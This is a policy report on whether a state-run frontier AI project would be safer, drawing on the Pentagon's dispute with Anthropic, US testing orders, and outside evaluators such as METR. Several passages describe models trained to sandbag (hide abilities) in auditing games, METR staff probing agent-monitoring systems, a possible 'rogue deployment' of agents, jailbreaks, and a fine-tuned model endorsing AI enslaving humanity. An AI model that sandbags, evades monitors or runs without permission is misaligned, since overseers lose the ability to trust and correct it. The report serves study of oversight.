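No government was building its own frontier models in 2026, so nobody can observe a state project directly. But governments have bought such models, tested them, cut off access to them and fought with the companies that make them. The officials who did these things, or their successors, would run a state project. Most of the evidence comes from the United States under one president, so it is a better guide to an American project begun soon than to state projects in general.

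### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed facts of how the relationship broke down. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, used a special version of Claude on looser terms than ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

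In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI services contract. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin observed that the department was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

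Anthropic still refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page justification on the next business day. Hegseth formally approved the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

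The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The table draws on Lin's order and, for the Washington case, on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures in March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
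| Main ruling | Found the measures unlawful on 27 August | Upheld the designation on 25 September |
| Reasoning | The government was punishing a critic, which violates the First Amendment | Weighing the risks of new technology is the secretary's responsibility |

According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals judges in the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions. But they held that the company's motives did not matter under the statute, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as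 supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

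Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quoted him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for weapons development and battlefield management. The ban he described is much broader than the two limits that, according to the court record, remained in dispute. The same article reported that the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

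### Obedient is not the same as aligned

The dispute shows that a military wants AI that will do anything lawful without a supplier's permission, and will use severe threats to get it. It shows much less about unaligned AI, because the two sides mostly disagreed about who may set limits on a powerful tool, which is a question about misuse and power concentration. Claude would be doing what its makers intended if it refused to select targets because Anthropic had trained it to refuse, and if it spied on millions of Americans under orders, it might be perfectly aligned with the people giving them.

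One of Anthropic's arguments concerned alignment. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Lin noted in the order that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that this is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. Taking people out of the decision to fire removes a chance to notice such a departure. Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised these concerns. This is a worrying answer to a technical warning, because a vendor may stay silent to keep a contract.

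Michael also came close to the problem of unaligned AI in the memo, warning that the military would be operating a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. But the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. If hidden flaws had been the main concern, the department would have needed to apply the same test to every supplier. Instead, it singled out Anthropic because it did not trust the company. Officials were alert to deliberate corruption of a model but less interested in whether one might go wrong without anybody intending it.

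The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Commanders need to know in advance what their equipment will do. A state project would solve this, because the government would train the model itself.

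As a private company, Anthropic could refuse the government, explain its reasons in public and sue when the government retaliated. A government monopoly would leave no one in that position. Staff at a state project would have weaker protection, because the Supreme Court held in Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. An engineer whose managers punished her for telling them a model was unsafe would have to rely on whistleblower laws.

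### Voluntary review, then a sudden ban

American policy on testing frontier models has changed several times. President Joe Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, CGTN (2026) reported. In May 2026, the White House withdrew a new order after technology executives had gathered to watch Trump sign it. He issued another version on 2 June, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026).

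Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking, and a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine powerful models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists both among the order's tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this decision belongs to an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stresses that developers need no licence or clearance.

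A review of this kind might catch a model that would help criminals break into a power station, but it would reveal little about the model's goals. Cyber tests measure how much damage a model could do, not whether it would try, and a model can be good or bad at hacking whether or not it is aligned. The tests are still relevant, since an unaligned model would need hacking skills to escape and spread.

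Early in August, the leading companies met officials at the White House and agreed on the voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was keeping the framework secret, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Outside experts therefore cannot check whether the tests are any good. The Cairo Review reported that several executives believed the government expected early access to their models whether or not a rule required it. A company that depends on the government for contracts, chips or permits may find it hard to decline a voluntary review.

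The government had already gone beyond voluntary measures in June. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it directed Anthropic under export control law to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

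The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business had apparently alerted the government, while Anthropic thought the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The restriction was temporary.

This was the clearest test so far of whether a government can stop a frontier model quickly. Both models were offline soon after the letter arrived, so in that sense the government succeeded. But the directive restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with the danger. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, while a foreign engineer at Anthropic who might have helped to fix it lost access. The directive also dealt with misuse, and cutting off customers would not stop an unaligned model from acting inside the company.

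Nobody has clearly established who had the authority to decide. The Cairo Review found that cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House seemed to have improvised the decision together, and it expected the episode to strengthen calls for a formal process. A government monopoly would settle who has authority, because the project's leaders would answer to whichever official the law named, but so would a statute giving one regulator the power to suspend any company's model.

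### "The risk of not being first"

In September 2026, Trump rejected company leaders' calls to slow down, replying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Hashim and colleagues. Vice President JD Vance told companies that thought they were building Frankenstein's monster to stop building it instead of asking for regulation. The administration therefore wanted the country to win the race but left each company to decide when the race had become too dangerous.

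Later that month, Trump hosted the heads of the leading companies and secured a one-page accord. They agreed to internal safety controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. The accord is voluntary, and an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), described it as self-policing. An order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

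On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His deputies are Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its assessment of the risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

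As the Wall Street Journal described it, the task force's charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Clayton told the newspaper that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with other risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. An official who thinks that coming second is the main danger will find it hard to give up any of a lead for safety. In the race models, this attitude corresponds to high enmity.

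The task force may still be useful. It will consider whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a duty might have revealed Google's break-ins months earlier. But the charter also covers the consequences of excessive regulation, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the effort lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

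All this suggests that the present American government would be more likely to use a monopoly to speed up AI development than to slow it down. It is weaker evidence of what the same officials would do after a serious accident. It is easier for officials to leave risk to companies when the companies would take the blame, but a president whose own project had lost control of a model could not blame anyone else.

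### What public testers can do

A state project would need people who understand frontier models, and the best evidence that governments can employ them comes from their AI testing institutes. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That year it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

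Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute have found problems that the companies missed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. It also found that safeguards against biological misuse had improved. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past them in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later.

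The institute has also studied a problem much closer to unaligned AI. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of researchers trained some models to hide their abilities under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Looking only at the models' answers failed because the deceptive models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods that examine a model's inner workings seemed promising but were also vulnerable. A public body helped design a hard test of its own methods and published the failure, which is a sign of competence. But the result is bad news for any developer, public or private, that relies on tests to detect hidden abilities.

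The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That year it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In September 2025, CAISI reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The comparison was useful, but the commerce secretary used it to promote American AI, which shows how national rivalry can affect what a public tester studies and publicizes.

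Both institutes have far smaller budgets than the companies. The money from Anthropic's stock-market listing would fund the British institute at its 2025 budget for about 900 years. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. A tester does not need to match a company's budget, because testing a model costs far less than training one. But these figures show that neither government has any experience running frontier development. A state project would have to take over the companies' staff and facilities, and the institutes could supply only a small part of its leadership.

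Expertise and authority also belong to different bodies. The institutes cannot block a release, and companies give them access voluntarily. In the United States, the June order gave the NSA the final say on covered models, although CAISI already had testing arrangements with developers. The Commerce Department posted a page announcing that Google, xAI and Microsoft had joined CAISI's voluntary evaluations, but the page soon disappeared, according to the Cairo Review.

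Other parts of the American government contradicted each other more openly. While the Pentagon was in court calling Anthropic a security risk, the NSA and NASA began using the company's Mythos model, and White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The people who judged the supplier and those who wanted its product were apparently pursuing different policies, whereas race models treat a state as a single decision-maker.

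### Why China does not own its laboratories

The Chinese government could take over its AI companies far more easily than the American government could, but it has chosen to steer them instead. The Cairo Review described how officials can do this through Communist Party channels inside companies, cybersecurity reviews, data rules and partnerships with state-owned firms, as well as by controlling registration and access to compute. A laboratory that wants chips or government customers has good reason to follow officials' informal guidance.

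Official slogans suggest that letting private companies develop AI is settled policy in China. The country's leaders call for "self-reliant and controllable" technology, which means independence from foreign suppliers and does not require state ownership. Their phrase for military AI is "safe, reliable, controllable", which reserves final authority for the state but still lets private companies build the systems. A 2025 law on the private economy confirmed that private firms remain important, and AI policy documents give considerable attention to researchers' pay and their freedom to move between companies and institutes.

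According to The Cairo Review, Beijing fears that nationalization would drive researchers away and leave a laboratory answering to too many bureaucrats and falling behind even with privileged access to compute. This judgement deserves some weight because few governments have more experience of running state companies, but it concerns the speed of AI development. Someone worried about unaligned AI might see slower development under state ownership as an advantage, as long as the slower laboratory was no more careless. China's reason for leaving its companies private is therefore not evidence that private ownership is safer.

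China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are designed largely to control the content that models produce for users. They exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A laboratory could therefore train an unaligned system and use it for its own research without these rules applying, much as it could under the American arrangements.

### Would a state be more careful?

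The argument for trusting a state begins with its freedom from commercial pressure. The Fable 5 directive supports this, since officials shut off two valuable models over a risk that their maker, Anthropic, considered small. But Anthropic lost the sales, not the government. The American government has so far shown only that it can halt somebody else's model. It has not yet halted one of its own, which would slow it in a race that Trump and Clayton think it must win.

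Elected governments also answer to voters, who seem more cautious than their leaders. In a September 2026 poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60% of voters wanted the United States to slow AI development for safety even if China got ahead. Some Republican candidates in close races moved towards this position, including Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, who said development had to slow down. But AI ranked only 22nd among voters' concerns, and a president can ignore the majority on an issue that decides few votes, as Trump did. Voters would also know less about a classified project than they now do about the companies.

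Another weakness of states is that their policies change with their leaders. The long slowdown that the AI Futures Project thinks necessary would have to outlast several presidents. Suppose it had to last 12 years, and each of the three presidential elections in that time had a 30% chance of ending it. The probability that it would survive is 0.7³, or 34%. Companies change their policies too, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise about safeguards in February 2026. But if one of five companies abandons caution, the others can keep their own policies, while a new president could change the policy for all of a country's frontier research in a day. A law or treaty would be harder to reverse than an executive order, which is one reason it matters whether a monopoly is established by an act of Congress.

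States can also exempt themselves from rules they impose on others. The European Union's AI Act, the strictest major AI law, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, limiting AI to "all lawful uses" does not rule out autonomous weapons, because no federal statute bans them. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can rewrite it. A state AI project would probably count as national security work from the start, so the law creating it would have to say expressly that safety rules applied to it.

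## Whether independent safety organisations could survive a monopoly

If a state project wrote its own safety rules, outsiders would need a way to check whether it followed them. A few small organisations now do part of this work for private developers. METR tests how capable AI agents are and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for deception, Redwood Research designs safeguards meant to work even if a model is unaligned, and SecureBio checks whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Whether such groups could continue under a government monopoly would depend largely on how much of the project's work the government classified.

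### What outside evaluators do

Independent safety organisations do much of their work inside the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about the AI agents they used internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's permission, but could not have made it very robust.

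According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Later in 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood did the same at OpenAI. Both attempts revealed new weaknesses. Someone with only the finished models could not have tested these systems.

Evaluators also check the companies' arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In an earlier review, METR (2026) read the full version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer, then assessed whether Anthropic had good reasons for each kind of redaction and whether the redacted material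 was important. Outside evaluators can therefore tell the public something about secret material without revealing it.

Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She argued that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgements. Routine inspections can work fairly well in secret because inspectors know what to look for, but evaluators of frontier AI are still working that out and need others to criticise their methods.

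According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has said that an outside evaluator should have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. In practice, an organisation needs staff who can recognise a model that is only pretending to be aligned, money from someone other than the developer, and the ability to see how the developer trains and guards its models.

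### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest investigation of a single company shows how far these needs can be met today. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for unaligned AI because faster progress leaves less time to find hidden goals in one model before the next arrives.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and internal documents. METR held about 15 interviews, and the two Anthropic researchers who seemed to know most about the question met its team frequently. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data.

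METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but considered that number very uncertain. Some employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a speed-up for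 one person does not mean an equal speed-up for the company.

The scores of unreleased models showed that progress had accelerated beyond a one-time jump. As thezvi pointed out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. An organisation that could study only public models would therefore have missed much of the acceleration.

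METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to want a less alarming result.

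The weak point was publication. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because a faster race would make unaligned AI more likely, but the cuts still leave the public with only part of the evidence for METR's conclusions.

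Anthropic has since offered METR better terms in a separate arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions. SecureBio, on a lower tier, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

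### The four needs under classification

A state could give evaluators at least as much access as Anthropic does, and a monopoly would leave them only one project to examine. METR lists 27 technical staff, so placing six people at one company takes more than a fifth of them. Placing six at each of five companies would take 30, more than METR has. Under a monopoly, it could assign all 27 to the same project.

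Under a government monopoly, officials would decide who received a security clearance. Foreign nationals generally cannot get an American one, which would exclude some researchers at American organisations and create difficulties for Apollo Research, which began in London. People with clearances also see only what they need for their task, which officials would have to define. This restriction suits an auditor checking a list of payments better than a researcher looking for a hidden goal in a model, who may not know which training record matters until she has seen it.

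Outside organisations can keep secrets to some extent. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive, such as which company's unreleased model it is testing, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. But someone stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026, and attackers later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If the officials running a state project feared Chinese spies, they would probably insist that evaluators work in the project's buildings, use its computers and leave their notes there.

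Money might be harder to find than access. METR depends on donations, has never accepted payment from an AI company, and does not take donations from employees of frontier companies. Donors still committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Under a monopoly, some of them might stop giving if they could never read the reports they paid for. A government contract would be the obvious replacement, but the government would also be the developer. The British government's testing institute already supports METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance, but neither builds frontier models, so this money creates much less of a conflict of interest.

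METR also relies on free use of the companies' models. An outside group that lost this access would need its own compute, which the state would be rationing.

A state project would also compete with these groups for staff. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, another research organisation, as sources of experts for the project's governing board. They might do more good there, but each one hired would weaken an independent group. Researchers who stayed outside would gradually be left with expertise only in old models. Those who joined would also find it difficult to return to public work, because people who have held certain clearances must submit their writing for government review for life. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former intelligence officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, although the government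 did not claim that the book contained classified information.

Classification would most damage evaluators' freedom to publish. An evaluator who breaks an agreement with a company may face a lawsuit and lose access, but one who reveals classified information may go to prison. Anthropic let METR say that important evidence was missing, whereas a government could classify the evidence, the conclusion and even the existence of the assessment. A government would also have less reason to compromise. Companies accept some outside criticism because they want customers, staff and legislators to trust them, but a project with guaranteed funding and no customers could manage without that trust for some time.

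### Three possible outcomes

Under a state project, the government might bring independent safety organisations in as cleared contractors, or leave them outside to work on theory and on whatever older or open-weight models they could obtain. The organisations might also close, either because the law banned their work or because they lost their access, donors and staff.

| Kind of work | Cleared contractors | Outside groups | Closure |
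|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the newest models | Continues, with secret results | Ends | Project staff only |
| Testing the project's monitoring and security | Continues, with secret results | Ends | Project staff only |
| Experiments on how training produces hidden goals | Continues on the newest models | Continues on older and open-weight models | Universities and foreign groups, where they can afford it |
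| Alignment theory | Continues, partly in secret | Continues in public | Universities and foreign groups |
| Contradicting the project | In private | In public, without inside evidence | Whistleblowers and foreign critics |

Work on older models can still produce important discoveries. In 2025, researchers outside the big companies used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers found the same effect in open-weight models, so other groups could repeat the experiment without OpenAI's help.

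But such research would miss a danger that appears only in more capable models. If open models were two years behind the project's, outsiders would be studying systems too weak to hide things that the newest ones could. With no new frontier weights from American companies, the best models they could get might be Chinese.

Cleared contractors would have the opposite problem, because they would have excellent evidence but could share it only with the people they were assessing. This arrangement would probably still reduce the risk from unaligned AI more than the other, as long as those people listened, because a private warning can stop a training run more easily than a public paper about last year's models, which usually cannot. The government could also clear some researchers and leave others free to publish, so that the outsiders could at least examine the contractors' methods.

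### Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission

The American nuclear programme offers some evidence of what happens to critics when a single government customer funds a field. In 1963, the Atomic Energy Commission asked John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, to set up a biomedical division at its Livermore laboratory and study the effects of radiation. In 1969, Gofman and his colleague Arthur Tamplin calculated that if the whole population received the average dose that federal guidelines allowed, at least 16,000 more Americans would develop cancer each year. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth of its level.

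The Commission replied that reactors exposed people to far less radiation than the limit allowed. Tamplin soon lost most of his research staff, and the Commission stopped paying for Gofman's cancer research. The laboratory gave budgetary reasons, but both men believed they were being punished. Gofman left in 1973.

Gofman and Tamplin had probably overestimated the number of deaths. In 1972, a National Academy of Sciences committee put the most likely figure at about 6,000 a year, but it agreed that the radiation limit was needlessly high. By then the Commission had proposed much stricter limits on releases from power reactors. The two critics lost their positions at the laboratory but won much of the argument. They were able to win it because their calculations used public data, which other scientists could check, and because Gofman had a professorship at Berkeley to return to. An evaluator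 with a security clearance, whose evidence was the behaviour of a secret model, would have no public data for independent scientists to check.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 by scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had more success from outside. It took part in the hearings on emergency reactor cooling that exposed the problem with the Commission being both promoter and regulator. In small-scale tests in Idaho, emergency cooling water had escaped before reaching the heated core. Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist, cited this result to argue that nobody had shown the systems would work.

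The hearings ran from January 1972 into 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. The Union could obtain internal documents and cross-examine engineers from the Commission and the manufacturers because the hearings were part of a public rule-making for civilian reactors. Under this questioning, the Commission's own specialists voiced the doubts that their superiors had not acted on. The Commission tightened its rules at the end of 1973, for instance by lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel cladding from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, but the Union thought the changes were far too small.

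The outsiders and the dissenting insiders needed each other, because Kendall and Ford could not have run the Idaho tests and the specialists had not been able to change the policy from within. A legal right to hearings on licensed commercial reactors brought them together. The Commission's own plutonium reactors, where secrecy was strictest, had no such hearings. A state AI project would at first resemble the plutonium reactors much more than the commercial ones.

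### How public cryptography survived

Cryptography shows that a research community can survive alongside a powerful secret agency. Until the 1970s, the NSA employed most of the American experts and published almost nothing. Then academics began making important discoveries of their own, including public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

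In 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to a professional society to warn that publishing cryptography research might break the law on arms exports. The agency said he had acted on his own. At a conference that October, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' papers for them, because the university's lawyers thought he could better withstand a prosecution. The following year, the NSA got the Patent Office to impose secrecy on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. In 1980, the NSA tried to take over funding for work by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. Adleman refused, fearing he would lose control over publication, and the National Science Foundation paid instead.

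Researchers and the NSA settled on a voluntary system in the early 1980s. Researchers could send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them, and it seldom asked for any.

Academic cryptography had several protections that alignment research might keep under a monopoly. Universities employed the researchers, a civilian agency was willing to fund them, and the Justice Department advised in 1978 that requiring scientists to get permission to publish would probably violate the First Amendment. But Congress could write a stricter law for AI, as it did for nuclear weapons. In 1979, a judge used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had written without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case only after a newspaper published similar information.

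The cryptographers also needed little equipment. A mathematician with paper and an ordinary computer could find a flaw in a code that the NSA had approved. Alignment theory and experiments on small models need similarly little, so they are the parts of the field most likely to survive, but researchers can't work out on paper what goals a particular frontier model has learned.

Public research was valuable even though the NSA's experts were better. In 1977 the government adopted an encryption standard with keys of only 56 bits. Hellman and his colleague Whitfield Diffie estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. The government dismissed their concern, but in 1998 a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days. The NSA had an interest in codes it could break, so its assurance that the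 keys were long enough was weak evidence.

Many outsiders wrongly suspected that the agency had planted a weakness in the standard's internal tables. Around 1990, academics discovered a way to attack codes and found that the tables resisted it unusually well, because the designers at IBM and the NSA had known of the attack since the 1970s and kept it secret. A secret organisation may therefore know more than its critics and have a good reason for a decision that looks suspicious. British government cryptographers had likewise worked out public-key methods by the mid-1970s, but their employer did not disclose this until 1997.

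### JASON and the single customer

The example of JASON suggests that people with security clearances can remain fairly independent. JASON is a group of a few dozen academic scientists that has advised the American government since 1960. It chooses its own new members, who spend several weeks each summer on classified and unclassified studies and then return to their universities.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, has sometimes told officials what they did not want to hear. In a secret report of 1967, four members concluded that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would hurt the United States more than it helped. In 1995, when some Pentagon officials wanted to keep the right to carry out small nuclear explosions, JASON found that the country could maintain its warheads without them. President Bill Clinton announced support for a complete test ban soon afterwards.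 The public did not see the Vietnam report until 2003, because the agency that commissions a study controls its release.

JASON has lost contracts because of its independence. In 2002, its main sponsor, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, wanted it to admit three new members the agency had chosen. JASON refused and lost the contract, but another Pentagon office soon took over. In 2019, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which Emil Michael later ran during the dispute with Anthropic, ended its support, and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads took over. Each time, JASON survived because several parts of the government wanted its advice and its members earned their living elsewhere.

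METR's position today is similar. If Anthropic denied it access, it could still work with OpenAI, Google and Meta. Under a monopoly, other agencies might offer to pay evaluators, but the state project would control the only domestic frontier models, so an evaluator that lost the project's goodwill would lose all access to them.

That dependence could make a favourable report much less informative. Suppose that one model in five has a serious hidden flaw, and that an independent evaluator finds and reports 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. A model that receives a clean report then has a 4.8% chance of being flawed. If the evaluator suppresses half the flaws it finds for fear of losing its only customer, that chance rises to 13%, and officials could not tell the difference from the report. An evaluator can contradict its only customer, as JASON did, but this works better if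 evaluators have other work and someone other than the customer can decide whether to renew their contract.

### Seven safety features for a state project

The expert board, emergency pauses and separate risk team that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed belong to a set of seven safety features, most of them checks inside the government:

1. rapid reporting of dangers, including a channel for dissent
2. rules for pausing development
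3. a board with binding authority
4. internal audit and a separate team that estimates risk
5. a division that tracks rival states and prepares for diplomacy
6. a programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements
7. limits on the use of AI to automate research

The board would have the most power. Its members would be civilians, and Hastings-Woodhouse modelled their appointment on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which was created by a 1988 law to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. The nuclear board can inspect facilities and make recommendations, but the department may reject them. The AI board's decisions on whether to train a new model or use it for research would bind the project. It would rule only on technical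 safety and leave strategy to others, although she conceded that fear of a rival could influence what the board regarded as safe.

Technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board before and after pre-training, before using the model internally and before giving it new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. A supermajority would have to agree each time. Hastings-Woodhouse doubted that anyone could make a watertight case for very advanced models before the project could train them, so she expected the project to need pauses.

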